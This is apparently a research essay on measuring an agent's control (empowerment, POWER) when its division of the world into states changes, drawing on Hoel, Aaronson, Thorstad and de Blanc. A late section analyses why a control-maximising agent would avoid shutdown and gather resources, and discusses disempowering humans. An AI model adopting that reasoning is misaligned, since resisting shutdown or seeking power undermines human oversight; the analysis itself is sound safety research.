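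Merging states without changing this behaviour requires a condition called *bisimulation*. In the form given in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026), two states can share a cell if, for every action, they lead to each combination of next reading and next cell with the same probability. Because the condition refers to the cells it defines, one starts with the broadest possible grouping, splits any cell whose members fail the condition, and repeats until no cell needs splitting.

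Cifuentes gives the example of a device that outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on while the agent chooses "continue", and freezes for one step when the agent chooses "stay". One model of the device has four states and another has two. Merging the first state of the larger model with the third, and the second with the fourth, gives the smaller model.

We can picture the four states as positions on a wheel that turns one notch at each "continue". A display shows 0 at positions 1 and 3, and 1 at positions 2 and 4. We first group the positions into cells by what the display shows. "Continue" leads from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4. Since 2 and 4 are in the same cell, positions 1 and 3 pass the test. Positions 2 and 4 pass for the same reason. Both pairs also pass the test for "stay", so two states are enough.

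The merge matters for control. In three steps the agent can bring the wheel to any of its four positions, which gives it 2 bits of world-state empowerment. In the two-state model it has 1 bit. The other bit was control over a difference that no reading would ever reveal. (The wheel and its scores are new here.)

Now suppose the wheel always jams at position 4. "Continue" from position 2 leads to a 0, while "continue" from position 4 leaves the display at 1, so positions 2 and 4 no longer belong in the same cell. Positions 1 and 3 then lead to different cells, so they must be separated too. The procedure keeps this distinction because the agent can detect it, though only after two presses.

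The same test gives sensible answers in the earlier examples. A lamp with a dead bulb and a lamp that is switched off both look dark, but the "bright" command distinguishes them, so they remain separate states. States that differ only in the cat's position merge if the light meter never responds to the cat. If the corridor robot can't detect the latches, even indirectly, their eight arrangements merge and the robot goes back to preferring the left room. States that differ only in the contents of an unread blog also merge, provided the agent itself can't read it.

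Rosas and colleagues point out that if the starting model has hidden states, merging states may lead to a model that can't shrink further but isn't the smallest possible. Two people could therefore start from different correct models and finish with different divisions. Allowing negative probabilities does lead to a unique minimum, but nobody can run such a model as a simulation or count its outcomes in the ordinary way.

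The better solution for our purposes is to group histories of actions and readings. Two histories belong to the same group, called a *predictive state*, if they lead to the same predictions about all later readings, whatever the agent does next. Rosas and colleagues prove that predictive states form the unique smallest model whose states use only information from the past, and that every other model of that kind reduces to it.

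Predictive states are the best candidate so far for a division that nobody chose. If two physical theories make the same predictions about every reading the agent could ever get, they have the same predictive states, even if their unobserved mechanisms differ. An agent that measured its control over predictive states would therefore give itself the same score under both theories. That consequence isn't in the paper, but it follows from the uniqueness result.

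Dividing the world into predictive states has the odd result that finding something out counts as control, because a predictive state describes the agent's evidence. Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup, and the agent can either look at it or leave it alone. Nothing the agent does affects the coin, so it has 0 bits of control over whether the coin shows heads. But looking leads to one of two predictive states ("heads" or "tails"), and not looking leads to a third ("don't know"). Whether the agent looked can always be worked out from the resulting state, so the agent has 1 bit of control over its predictive state.

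### What the predictive states depend on

The predictive states depend on the interface, since different sensors would reveal different things, and on which future actions one considers. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) describes a world with only two hidden states. One action resets the state by a fair coin toss, the other leaves it unchanged, and each reading is a noisy measurement of the state.

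If each report is right 90% of the time, an agent that resets and sees a 1 should be 90% confident that the state is 1. If it holds and sees another 1, its confidence rises to 98.8%, and a third 1 raises it to 99.9%. (The percentages are new calculations.) Each level of confidence gives slightly different predictions, so each counts as a separate predictive state. There are infinitely many levels because the agent could hold forever. Baltieri and colleagues then add a fixed controller that never holds more than twice before resetting. The number of states becomes finite because only the sequences this controller produces need to be considered.

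The infinite version seems right for control, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do. But an agent that learns its world model from experience will tend to learn about the sequences it usually produces. If its habits change, its list of states may change too, even though the world and the agent's sensors have not.

A small change in the world can also have a large effect on the agent's measured control. Suppose the wheel sticks at position 4 once in a million attempts, so rarely that the agent will probably never see it happen. The predictions from positions 1 and 3 now differ very slightly, so an exact procedure has to treat all four positions as separate states. The agent's three-step control over predictive states then rises from 1 bit to 2.

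According to Cifuentes, some simple devices have correct hidden-state models so different that no approximate merging connects them. Predictive models offer some reassurance. Under a condition on their belief states, the predictive model of a slightly altered device still maps onto the original device's model with a small error, so the four-position model of the faulty wheel is still approximately the two-state model. But this result is about predictions, whereas empowerment depends on the number of distinctions. The agent could ignore differences below some threshold, but someone would have to choose it.

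The sensor version of empowerment avoids this jump. After three steps the agent can make the display show either 0 or 1, so it has 1 bit of control whether or not the wheel has the rare fault. However, this version measures only the reading at a particular moment and misses differences that would show up later.

### Choosing the most informative scale

Erik Hoel, who studies causation in complex systems, has a different way of picking a division, though he didn't design it for measuring an agent's control. His measure can be higher for a coarse division than for the finest one. Empowerment can't be, because splitting states never lowers it, by the data-processing inequality. An agent looking for the division with the highest empowerment could therefore always choose the finest one.

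The measure is *effective information*. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, imagines an experimenter who sets a system to each of its n states equally often and watches what state comes next. Then

Effective information = I(S; S′), with every state S equally likely

Effective information has almost the same formula as empowerment, with states in place of actions. Empowerment uses whichever input probabilities give the highest result, while effective information makes all inputs equally likely. Hoel also writes effective information as log2 n multiplied by the system's *effectiveness*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls when outcomes are random or many states lead to the same outcome. Merging states lowers log2 n, but it can raise effectiveness enough to increase the product.

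Hoel's main example has eight states. Each of the first seven leads with equal probability to any of those seven, and the eighth always leads to itself. Effective information is about 0.54 bits (Hoel prints 0.55). Merging the first seven states into one leaves two states that each always lead to themselves, which raises effective information to 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase *causal emergence* and concludes that the coarse model can capture the system's causal structure better than the fine one.

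The system's capacity, however, is 1 bit at both scales. An experimenter working with all eight states could choose the eighth half the time and one of the first seven the other half. The next state would then always show whether the experimenter had chosen the eighth. An agent that computes empowerment already weights its choices this way, so it gains nothing from the coarser model.

Hoel makes the connection central to his account. In his view, moving to a coarser model is one way to shift the input probabilities towards those that achieve capacity, and the more freedom a modeller has, the closer effective information can get to capacity.

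The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the emergence comes entirely from changing the probabilities of the states. *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)* uses a simpler system in which states 1 to 7 all lead to state 1 and state 8 leads to itself. Hoel's calculation again gives 0.54 bits for the eight fine states and 1 bit for the two coarse ones. Aaronson points out that if the fine states are equally likely, the coarse states have probabilities 7/8 and 1/8, but Hoel's calculation resets them to 1/2 each. If one keeps 7/8 and 1/8, the coarse model also gives 0.54 bits and the emergence disappears.

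Hoel anticipated part of this objection in 2016, when he suggested that a system's natural inputs might follow a regular pattern that happens to match a coarse description. Aaronson answers that they could just as well follow many other patterns. He posted Hoel's response but stood by his view. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) argues that carrying fine-scale probabilities up to the coarse description would be absurd in ordinary science, since anyone studying a light switch and a bulb would have to weight their states by the number of atoms in each.

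The point about switches is a fair reason to choose input probabilities that suit the question, but it doesn't show why equal probabilities should identify the correct scale. A control-maximising agent is concerned with what it can bring about. Capacity measures this, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how often anyone else flips the switch.

### What it means to set a coarse state

Another objection is that an experimenter's intervention on a coarse state can be ambiguous. Total cholesterol is a familiar example from the philosophy of causation. It includes both LDL and HDL, which have different effects on the heart, so the effect of raising the total depends on which one goes up.

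Hoel's method removes the ambiguity by averaging equally over all the fine states inside a coarse one. In another of his examples, he merges seven states that behave differently from one another. The first never leads to the sixth or seventh state, while the third leads to one of them a third of the time. Merging them still raises effective information, from 0.81 bits to 1 bit, but the resulting "cause" is a mixture of different causes.

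The averaging is a particular problem when models change. If a finer model split the third state into ten, that state's effects would count ten times in the average instead of once. The supposed effect of setting the coarse state would change, although the system had not. Despite these objections, the method is still in use. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) gives equal probability to every coarse state and then to every fine state within it, but it allows the modeller to merge causes while leaving their effects in full detail.

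The length of a time step matters too. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 3, and states 3 and 4 each lead to themselves. Over one step, the four-state model has 1.5 bits of effective information and every merger lowers it. Over two steps, states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 3. The four-state model now has 0.81 bits, and merging those three states raises it to 1 bit. An agent using Hoel's rule would therefore replace four states with two just because it had started modelling the system every two seconds instead of every second. (This example is a new calculation.)

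### What the 2025 version changes

In his 2025 theory, Hoel drops the factor log2 n and scores each scale by how reliably causes produce their effects and how specific each effect is to its cause. This score is equivalent to the old effectiveness. He also no longer looks for a single best scale. He starts from the finest model, merges states one step at a time, and credits each step with what it adds to the score, so several scales can contribute to one system.

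The new measure detects emergence in cases where the old one did not. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads at random to any member of its own group. Effective information is 1 bit both before and after merging each group into a single state, so there was no emergence under the old theory, but effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. Hoel still recommends equal input probabilities but no longer requires them, and he reports gains even when he uses the observed probabilities at both scales.

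As a measure of control, though, the new score has a serious drawback. Hoel's 2016 paper compares a switch that turns a bulb on and off with a dial that sets a bulb to any of 256 levels. The switch has 1 bit of effective information and the dial has 8, but both have an effectiveness of 1, so an agent that maximised the new score would have no reason to prefer the dial. Hoel notes that one can restore the size factor to select a single detailed scale, but one must then choose again how much size should count.

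The new theory also depends on the order in which one merges states, and Hoel lists combining all the possible orders as unfinished work. In the more general framework of *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), whether emergence occurs depends on how one merges states and which property one wants to improve. Picking the best merger reduces this dependence only for a fixed property and constraints, and several mergers may be equally good, or none may improve the property.

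Effective information is still useful. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that it supports an epistemic form of emergence, one that concerns what we can know about a system. A scientist choosing a convenient model could reasonably use it that way, but a control-maximising agent needs more because it will act on the division it picks.

If every fine state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one, the finest description already has the maximum score, so merging states cannot raise it. Hoel accepts this and says it is an open question whether fundamental physics is like that. If it is, an agent that adopted a complete physical theory and applied his rule would count every microscopic state.

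### A duplicate button

A further problem with applying effective information directly to an agent's actions is that adding a redundant action can lower it. If an agent has two buttons that lead to different outcomes, and each button is equally likely, effective information is 1 bit, the same as capacity. If a third button is added that does exactly what the first one does, and all three are equally likely, one outcome has probability 2/3 and the other 1/3, so effective information falls to 0.918 bits. Capacity stays at 1 bit, since the agent can ignore the extra button.

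The lamp device's fourth command, which leaves the lamp alone, is a duplicate of this kind.

| Case | Effective information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Two buttons, two outcomes | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One of them duplicated | 0.918 bits | 1 bit |
| Nine buttons for one outcome, one for the other | 0.469 bits | 1 bit |
| Lamp device, starting with the lamp off | 1.5 bits | 1.585 bits |

These figures are new calculations. A robot that maximised effective information over its actions would have a reason to avoid rooms with spare buttons. It would also lower its score if it started to distinguish between pressing the first button with its left finger and with its right. Empowerment has neither problem, which is a good reason to keep the maximum over p(a) in the formula.

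### Where the agent ends

The predictive states and the duplicate-button calculation both assume that we know what the agent's actions and readings are. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this depends on a choice. They use a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its actions to pursue them. They say an observer needs a standard from outside the system to decide whether it meets each condition, and they call the set of four standards a *reference frame*.

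They borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick might be part of the person using it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, one could draw the boundary of a learning program around a whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the network's last few layers. They cite earlier work by Nan Jiang showing that quantities such as the best policy can change with the boundary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a mathematical definition of reference frames to later work.

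In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. They prefer to classify systems by how each one transforms its inputs and whether that transformation changes with experience.

The objection seems too hasty. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and people still measure it and get it right or wrong. Kagan and colleagues' own classification also needs someone to decide what counts as an input or an output, and they acknowledge that the boundary between a system and its environment can be fuzzy. But they have identified a problem for an agent that maximises control, which could raise its score just by redescribing itself if it could choose its own frame. A car's speed can depend on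 the frame without causing this problem because the car isn't trying to maximise it.

A new example, a robot with a worn motor, illustrates this. At a workbench, each of the robot's four commands is meant to move its arm to a different position. Each command works 70% of the time, and otherwise the arm goes to one of the other three positions at random. At a radio desk, the same commands reliably turn a lamp on or off. If the boundary lies between the robot's processor and its motor, the commands are its actions. It has 0.64 bits of control at the workbench and 1 bit at the desk, so it goes to the desk.

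Suppose the robot's new model treats the motor as part of the robot. Its actions at the workbench are now the movements the arm actually makes, and each one puts the arm in a definite position. Control at the workbench becomes 2 bits, so the robot goes there instead. The motor is still as unreliable as before, but the new model places that unreliability inside the agent, so it no longer reduces empowerment.

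Predictive states do not solve this problem, because they take the interface as given. De Blanc's assumption that an agent's outputs and readings stay fixed when its ontology changes is therefore substantial. It rules out both models that move the boundary and physical changes to the agent's sensors and motors.

A designer can keep the boundary fixed by tying it to something physical, such as the wires that carry commands out of the processor. Turner's point about encodings helps here, because which signals travel along those wires is a matter of fact. But the designer still has to choose the wires. If the boundary is in a different place in the robot's new model, the new score measures the control of a different system. Comparing it with the old score then can't show whether the robot has gained control, any more than comparing the scores of two different robots could.

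## Finding the comparisons that do not depend on the division into states

Even if the robot's designer fixes its boundary, there may be no clearly right way to divide the world into states. Some comparisons between situations might still come out the same under every division. For example, a robot with a key that it doesn't have to use should have at least as much control as a robot with no key.

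### When one situation includes another

Suppose the robot is at the door of a shed. It can leave the door open or shut, and if it has a key, it can also lock the door. There are five ways to divide these three outcomes into cells, and having the key doesn't lower the robot's score under any of them.

| Cells | Empowerment without key | Empowerment with key | POWER without key | POWER with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
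| open / shut / locked | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| open / shut or locked | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| open or shut / locked | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| open or locked / shut | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| all three together | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(POWER here gives each cell an independent uniform reward and counts only the final state, as it did for the two rooms.)

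This is a case of a more general result, newly derived from standard theorems. A probability distribution over outcomes is *attainable* from a situation if the agent can produce it there by following one course of action or by choosing at random among several. Situation A *includes* situation B if every distribution attainable from B is also attainable from A. If A includes B, then A has at least as much capacity and POWER as B under every coarse-graining of the outcomes.

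Merging outcomes adds their probabilities, so two distributions that are equal before a merge are equal after it. So if A includes B under a fine division, it also includes B under every coarser one.

For capacity, let b be a course of action in B, and take the p(b) that achieves B's capacity. For each b, the agent in A can choose at random among its own courses of action, a, in a way that gives the same distribution over outcomes. Suppose it draws b from p(b) and then draws a accordingly. The outcome depends on b only through a, so by the data-processing inequality

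capacity of B = I(b; S′) ≤ I(a; S′) ≤ capacity of A

For POWER, the best expected reward in A under any reward function is the maximum over everything attainable there. That includes everything attainable in B, so the best in A can't be lower than the best in B. Since this is true for every reward function, it is also true of the average over whatever distribution of reward functions the designer chose. (If rewards also arrive along the way, an "outcome" has to be the whole path.) The same argument works for attainment with any family of goals, provided the agent pursues each goal as well as it can.

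The random choice matters when actions are unreliable. The lamp device with a working dimmer includes the same device with a faulty dimmer, whose "dim" command gives dim or bright light with equal probability. Tossing a coin to choose between dim and bright light on the working device reproduces the fault.

Nasser (2017), in *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, proves the same condition for communication channels. One channel can imitate another by randomising its inputs exactly when every output distribution of the other is a mixture of the first channel's output distributions. Suppose also that the agent is given a random message, and a referee who sees only the outcome has to name the message by a fixed rule. Nasser proves that the agent's best chance of having the message named correctly is at least as high in A as in B, for every set of messages and every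 rule, exactly when A includes B. The messages can be read as goals, and the referee's rule as a definition of what fulfils each goal. If A does not include B, the agent therefore has a better chance of success in B than in A for some set of goals and some definition of what fulfils them.

A better-known theorem by David Blackwell covers the opposite end of the channel, where someone reads the output and then decides. Rauh and colleagues explain that one channel is at least as useful as another for every utility function exactly when scrambling the first channel's output can reproduce the second channel.

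In a deterministic world, we can also say exactly when the empowerment ranking doesn't depend on the division into states. If B can reach some outcome y that A can't, as well as at least one other outcome, then dividing the world into "y" and "everything else" gives B 1 bit of control and A none. So A scores at least as high as B under every division only if A can reach every outcome that B can, or if B leads to a single outcome and therefore has no control under any division.

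### When a new model denies the inclusion

If one set of reachable outcomes includes another, it still does in every coarser model, but not necessarily in a finer one. Suppose the robot learns that the shed has an alarm that doesn't go off for anyone carrying a key. Without the key, the robot can choose whether to set off the alarm and whether to leave the door open or shut, so it has four outcomes, or 2 bits. With the key it has three, all with the alarm silent, or 1.58 bits, so it should now prefer not to have the key.

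This case doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's condition was false. In the old model, "door open" covered both "open with the alarm ringing" and "open in silence", and only the robot without the key could choose between them. Merging the alarm states brings back the old model, in which the inclusion appeared to hold.

If the robot could throw the key away before reaching the shed, it would have all five outcomes and the inclusion would hold again. But the key would then be lying in the grass, and a still finer model might record that too. Suppose the model describes the world completely, including the robot, and no two states ever lead to the same later state. Then a world in which the robot once had the key never becomes exactly like one in which it didn't. At that level of detail, neither situation can include the other, and we can use the inclusion result only after deciding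 to ignore some traces of the past.

The inclusion still holds if the new details are random, with probabilities that depend only on the old outcome, because each old distribution then corresponds to exactly one new distribution.

Small exceptions also have little effect on POWER. Suppose the alarm works on only one day in a hundred, and the robot can't tell which. The robot with the key can then match anything the robot without it can do, except for a 1% chance of a different result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its best expected reward is at most 0.01 below the other robot's, so its POWER is at most 0.01 lower under any coarse-graining.

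### Red trains, blue trains and buses

Economists and philosophers have had a similar argument about how to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, show that three plausible axioms force us to rank sets of options by what they call the naive principle of counting the options. The axioms are roughly as follows:

- All sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
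- Two options offer more freedom than either one alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

In a deterministic world, an agent that maximises empowerment follows this counting rule, since log2 k goes up with k.

The usual objection is that options can be nearly identical. Suppose one station has red, blue and green trains to the city, while another has a red train and a bus. Neither station has all of the other's options. The first offers 1.58 bits of control and the second offers 1 bit. If we ignore colour, the first offers 0 bits and the second still offers 1, so the ranking depends on whether colour counts.

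The objection conflicts with the third axiom. By the first axiom, a red train alone offers as much freedom as a bus alone. By the third, adding a blue train to both preserves the tie, so a red train and a blue train together offer as much freedom as a bus and a blue train. But someone who doesn't care about colour would say that the two trains offer no choice.

Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems have the same weakness. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out their condition in a critique, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). One state has at least as much POWER as another under "most" reward distributions if its options contain a *copy* of the other's, meaning a set that matches the other's options after we swap the names of some states. Swapping "bus" with "blue train" turns the second station's options into two of the first station's, so the first station has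 at least as much POWER under most distributions. If we merge the colours, the second station has the first one's options plus a bus, and the result reverses. Literal inclusion, where one state has all of the other's options without any renaming, is harder to satisfy, but no coarse-graining can reverse it.

### Weighting the distinctions

One response is to keep all the options but give less weight to small differences between them. Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) compares counting the options with a ranking based on the range they cover. Such a ranking requires some way to tell how far apart two options are.

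Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, offer a more flexible method. Each attribute has a value, and the diversity of a set is the total value of the attributes that at least one member has. In a set of animals, for example, a second mammal doesn't add the value of "mammal" again, though it may add the value of attributes that no other member has.

For the stations, let each kind of vehicle be worth t and each individual vehicle be worth w. The first station scores t + 3w and the second scores 2t + 2w, so the first is ahead only if one more vehicle is worth more than one more kind.

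This method has two advantages when the model changes. If a new model divides the red train into two shades of red, the score stays the same until someone gives the shades their own values. And as long as no attribute has a negative value, adding options never lowers the score, so in a deterministic world, any comparison settled by one set of options including another holds under any such weights.

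But someone still has to choose the weights, and a control-maximising agent was supposed to have no purpose from which to derive them. The weights aren't an ordinary goal, since an agent can care about the difference between trains and buses without wanting to take the train, but they can come very close to one. If "the lamp is dim" has all the weight, the score depends only on whether the agent can make the lamp dim, so the agent cares only about keeping that one goal within reach. Spreading the weight over many attributes makes the objective less specific, but I think weighting still brings back part of a purpose, namely a view about which differences are worth controlling.

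The political philosopher Ian Carter tries to avoid this by measuring freedom and diversity without evaluating the options. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity* criticises this approach. Carter distinguishes actions physically, by their location and extent in space and time. A control-maximising agent could distinguish outcomes in a similar way, but its theory of space and time is part of its world model, so a new model might change the measurements. A purely physical measure might also give a pile of dust more weight than a light switch.

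*A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses an impossibility theorem to argue that freedom of choice isn't valuable for its own sake. It also notes that there is no consensus on how to measure freedom of choice. The argument is about what we should value, though, so someone could still build an agent that maximised some measure of control.

### Control over things that matter to nobody

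Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show how far empowerment can depart from what a person might want. In their setting, a robot is trying to empower a human whose goal it can't see. They define *goal revelation* as the mutual information between the human's goal and the path that the world takes, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching what happens. They then prove that

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to path ≤ empowerment

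The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the human wanted whichever goal came true. If the human usually succeeds, the guess is usually right. *Fano's inequality*, which relates the rate of wrong guesses to the uncertainty that remains, then gives a minimum for goal revelation. (This part assumes that all the goals are equally likely and no path satisfies two of them.)

The other two inequalities hold because the goal can affect the world only through the human's actions. The path can't contain more information about the goal than those actions transmit, and empowerment is the most information that any choice of actions could transmit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a broad version of empowerment, in which the outcome is the whole path and the human can react to what has already happened.

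None of these inequalities holds in reverse. In one example, the human has three moves and four possible goals, and the robot can choose between two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals, so the human can't achieve any of them. At each step the human can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 3 × log2 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. The second lets the human achieve any of the four goals with certainty, but it has only 13 possible paths (one of four goals at one of three times, or doing nothing), so its empowerment is log2 13, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would choose the useless switches, and the difference can grow without limit with more switches and steps.

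Neither interface includes the other, so this preference depends on the partition too. If we merge all the settings of the switches, the board falls from 9 bits to 0. But an agent that values control for its own sake has no candidate goals by which to judge the switches irrelevant, so under its objective 9 bits is better than 3.70.

In another example, the human pursues one of two goals and achieves it 90% of the time. If someone rewires the system so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to, the human never gets what they want. Goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the wiring can still work out the goal, but the floor from attainment falls from 0.53 bits to 0.

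This assumes that the human keeps pressing the same buttons. Both wirings make the same distributions attainable, so each includes the other, and a human who learned the new wiring would lose nothing. A control-maximising agent with an accurate model would also lose nothing. But if its new model mixed up two of its commands, it could compute the same control score as before while its plans went wrong.

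Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. In every state, the human had eight actions that led by chance to one of five outcomes, each a possible goal. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 bits and the floor was 0.274 bits. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation had the highest floor in 41.8%.

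Their comparison of this agreement to a coin flip seems too harsh, because two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. But every outcome in the simulations was a goal and nobody swapped any wires, which left out both of the problems in the examples. The simulations therefore show how well the measures agree in favourable conditions. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew, with the rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation (1 for identical rankings) dropping from 0.86 with three goals and four actions to 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

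### Does an unsettled objective still favour gathering resources?

A sceptic might say that an agent's objective isn't settled until its partition into states is, so we have no reason to expect it to seek power. Whether it would prefer the three trains or the train and the bus depends on which partition is used, and nobody has chosen one.

An agent's reason to gather resources may not depend on how it divides the world into states. If it can leave its money unspent without consequence, it can still reach every outcome it could reach without the money. An agent that couldn't decide between several partitions could average its scores over all of them, and having the money would never score lower than not having it. It would score strictly higher if at least one of those partitions gave it a higher score.

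The case for avoiding shutdown is stronger because it doesn't need inclusion. Once an agent's actions have no effect, its capacity is zero under every division into states. So as long as its interface stays the same, no new division can make an empowerment maximiser prefer being off to being on, though it could make the agent indifferent. POWER gives the same result if every state has the same average reward. Being off is then worth exactly that average, and an agent that can still act expects at least as much.

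The argument for gathering resources has more gaps. Having a key is different from fetching one. If fetching it takes two of the robot's four remaining moves, the robot may no longer be able to do something it could have done with all four, in which case the inclusion fails. (An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead from wherever it arrives would ignore the moves used to fetch the key.) Resources can also leave traces or attract attention, as in the alarm example.

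Thorstad's criticisms of the power-seeking theorems apply unevenly to a control-maximising agent. His *Dreamland* example resembles the dead end that was really a million states. It replaces shutdown with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and the agent can move around in this network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem must either accept this conclusion, which gives the danger an easy fix, or say that a sophisticated agent would see all those states as much the same, which means that counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

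A control-maximising agent would enter Dreamland if its model counted the sheep separately and gave it fewer states elsewhere. But Dreamland would be an unreliable safety measure. If the agent's next model merged the sheep, Dreamland would offer no more control than being switched off, and an agent that hadn't yet entered would have good reason to stay out.

Thorstad also objects that swapping an agent's rewards tells us little about how the real agent will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would be a robber, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. This is a good objection to using the theorems to predict what goals an AI system will have, but it doesn't apply to an agent that maximises POWER, because that agent's objective is the average over reward functions.

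Thorstad's other main complaint is that wanting some power doesn't imply wanting enough power to disempower humanity. He would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. A control-maximising agent has no such competing values to restrain it. The argument is still missing a step, though, because inclusion shows that an extra option can't hurt but not how much the agent would do to get one.

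In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's work on what we can conclude about agents if we assume very little about their designers. Gallow finds that such weak assumptions support only a few tendencies, such as keeping options open, preserving current goals and leaving less to chance. The inclusion result is similar, since it assumes almost nothing about what the agent counts as a state and supports little beyond keeping options open.

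Keeping options open might not mean taking power away from people. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could remove options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Capable people make possible some outcomes that the agent couldn't produce alone, but they would prevent some that it could otherwise reach. Neither the set of outcomes available with them nor the set available without them contains the other, so which one gives the agent more control depends on how its model divides the world into states.

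## Carrying the old objective into the new model

A traveller wants to live in whichever town has the most countries within a day's drive, and ranks the towns using an old atlas. A new atlas shows that one of the bridges never existed, and it marks a disputed region as a separate country. The traveller could keep the old ranking, redo it without the bridge but count countries as before, or redo it entirely from the new atlas, counting the disputed region as a country.

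A control-maximising agent has the same options when it replaces its world model, since the instruction "keep maximising control" doesn't settle which to take. The *carried score* gives each new state the control value that the corresponding old state had. The fixed-partition score updates the predictions but keeps the old list of outcomes, and the recomputed score updates both. (This three-way distinction is new, as are the control scores below.)

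When the robot from the two-room example discovers the latches, its carried and fixed-partition scores are still higher for the lamp room, while its recomputed score is higher for the shutter room. If it also learns that the lamp is unplugged, the lamp room's fixed-partition score falls to 0 while its carried score stays at 2 bits.

The carried and fixed-partition scores both need a *translation map*, a function that assigns to each state of the new model either a state of the old one or a probability distribution over old states. The map is easy to define for the latches, because every new state lies inside one old state. De Blanc devised a method for harder cases.

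### Finding a translation map

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each action x and a single matrix A, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next states from one current state. A subscript 0 marks the old model and a subscript 1 the new one.

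The translation map φ is a matrix too. Each column represents a new state and lists the probabilities of the old states that the new state might correspond to. If the agent had a utility function on the old states, the utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by the probabilities in its column.

He wants the map φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, φ should pair each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. He therefore looks for φ together with a map in the other direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse.

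With a good pair of maps, either model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. To predict what action x does in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply x there, and translate the result back. As a matrix product, read from right to left, this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ. The old model should also predict nearly the right sensor readings from a translated state, so A₀φ should be close to A₁. The same should hold with the two models swapped.

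"Close" here means a small *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q,

D(P ‖ Q) = sum over outcomes of P × log(P/Q)

This measures the cost of predicting with Q when the true distribution is P. It is zero if they match, and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses the maps that minimise

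the sum over actions x of [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The last two terms follow his description in words. His printed formula has an extra map in each, which doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

He searched for the minimum by *hill-climbing*, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the total. The search can stop at a pair of maps that no small change improves, even though a better pair exists. He ran it ten times, found several such stopping points, and reported the best.

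### A corridor with an extra cell

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The best map de Blanc found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. New cell 2 corresponds to old cell 2, and new cell 4 to old cell 3. The new middle cell corresponds to old cell 2 with probability 0.503 and old cell 3 with probability 0.496. The translated goal gives the right end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, so the agent should still stand at the right end. De Blanc says this agrees with intuition, though he allows, as a stretch, that the agent might stand one step short of the end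 because the corridor is longer than expected.

He also observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends but much less true of the middle. By his figures, the new middle cell comes back as itself with probability 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. This hardly matters for a goal that concerns only the right end.

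### Giving the corridor agent a control objective

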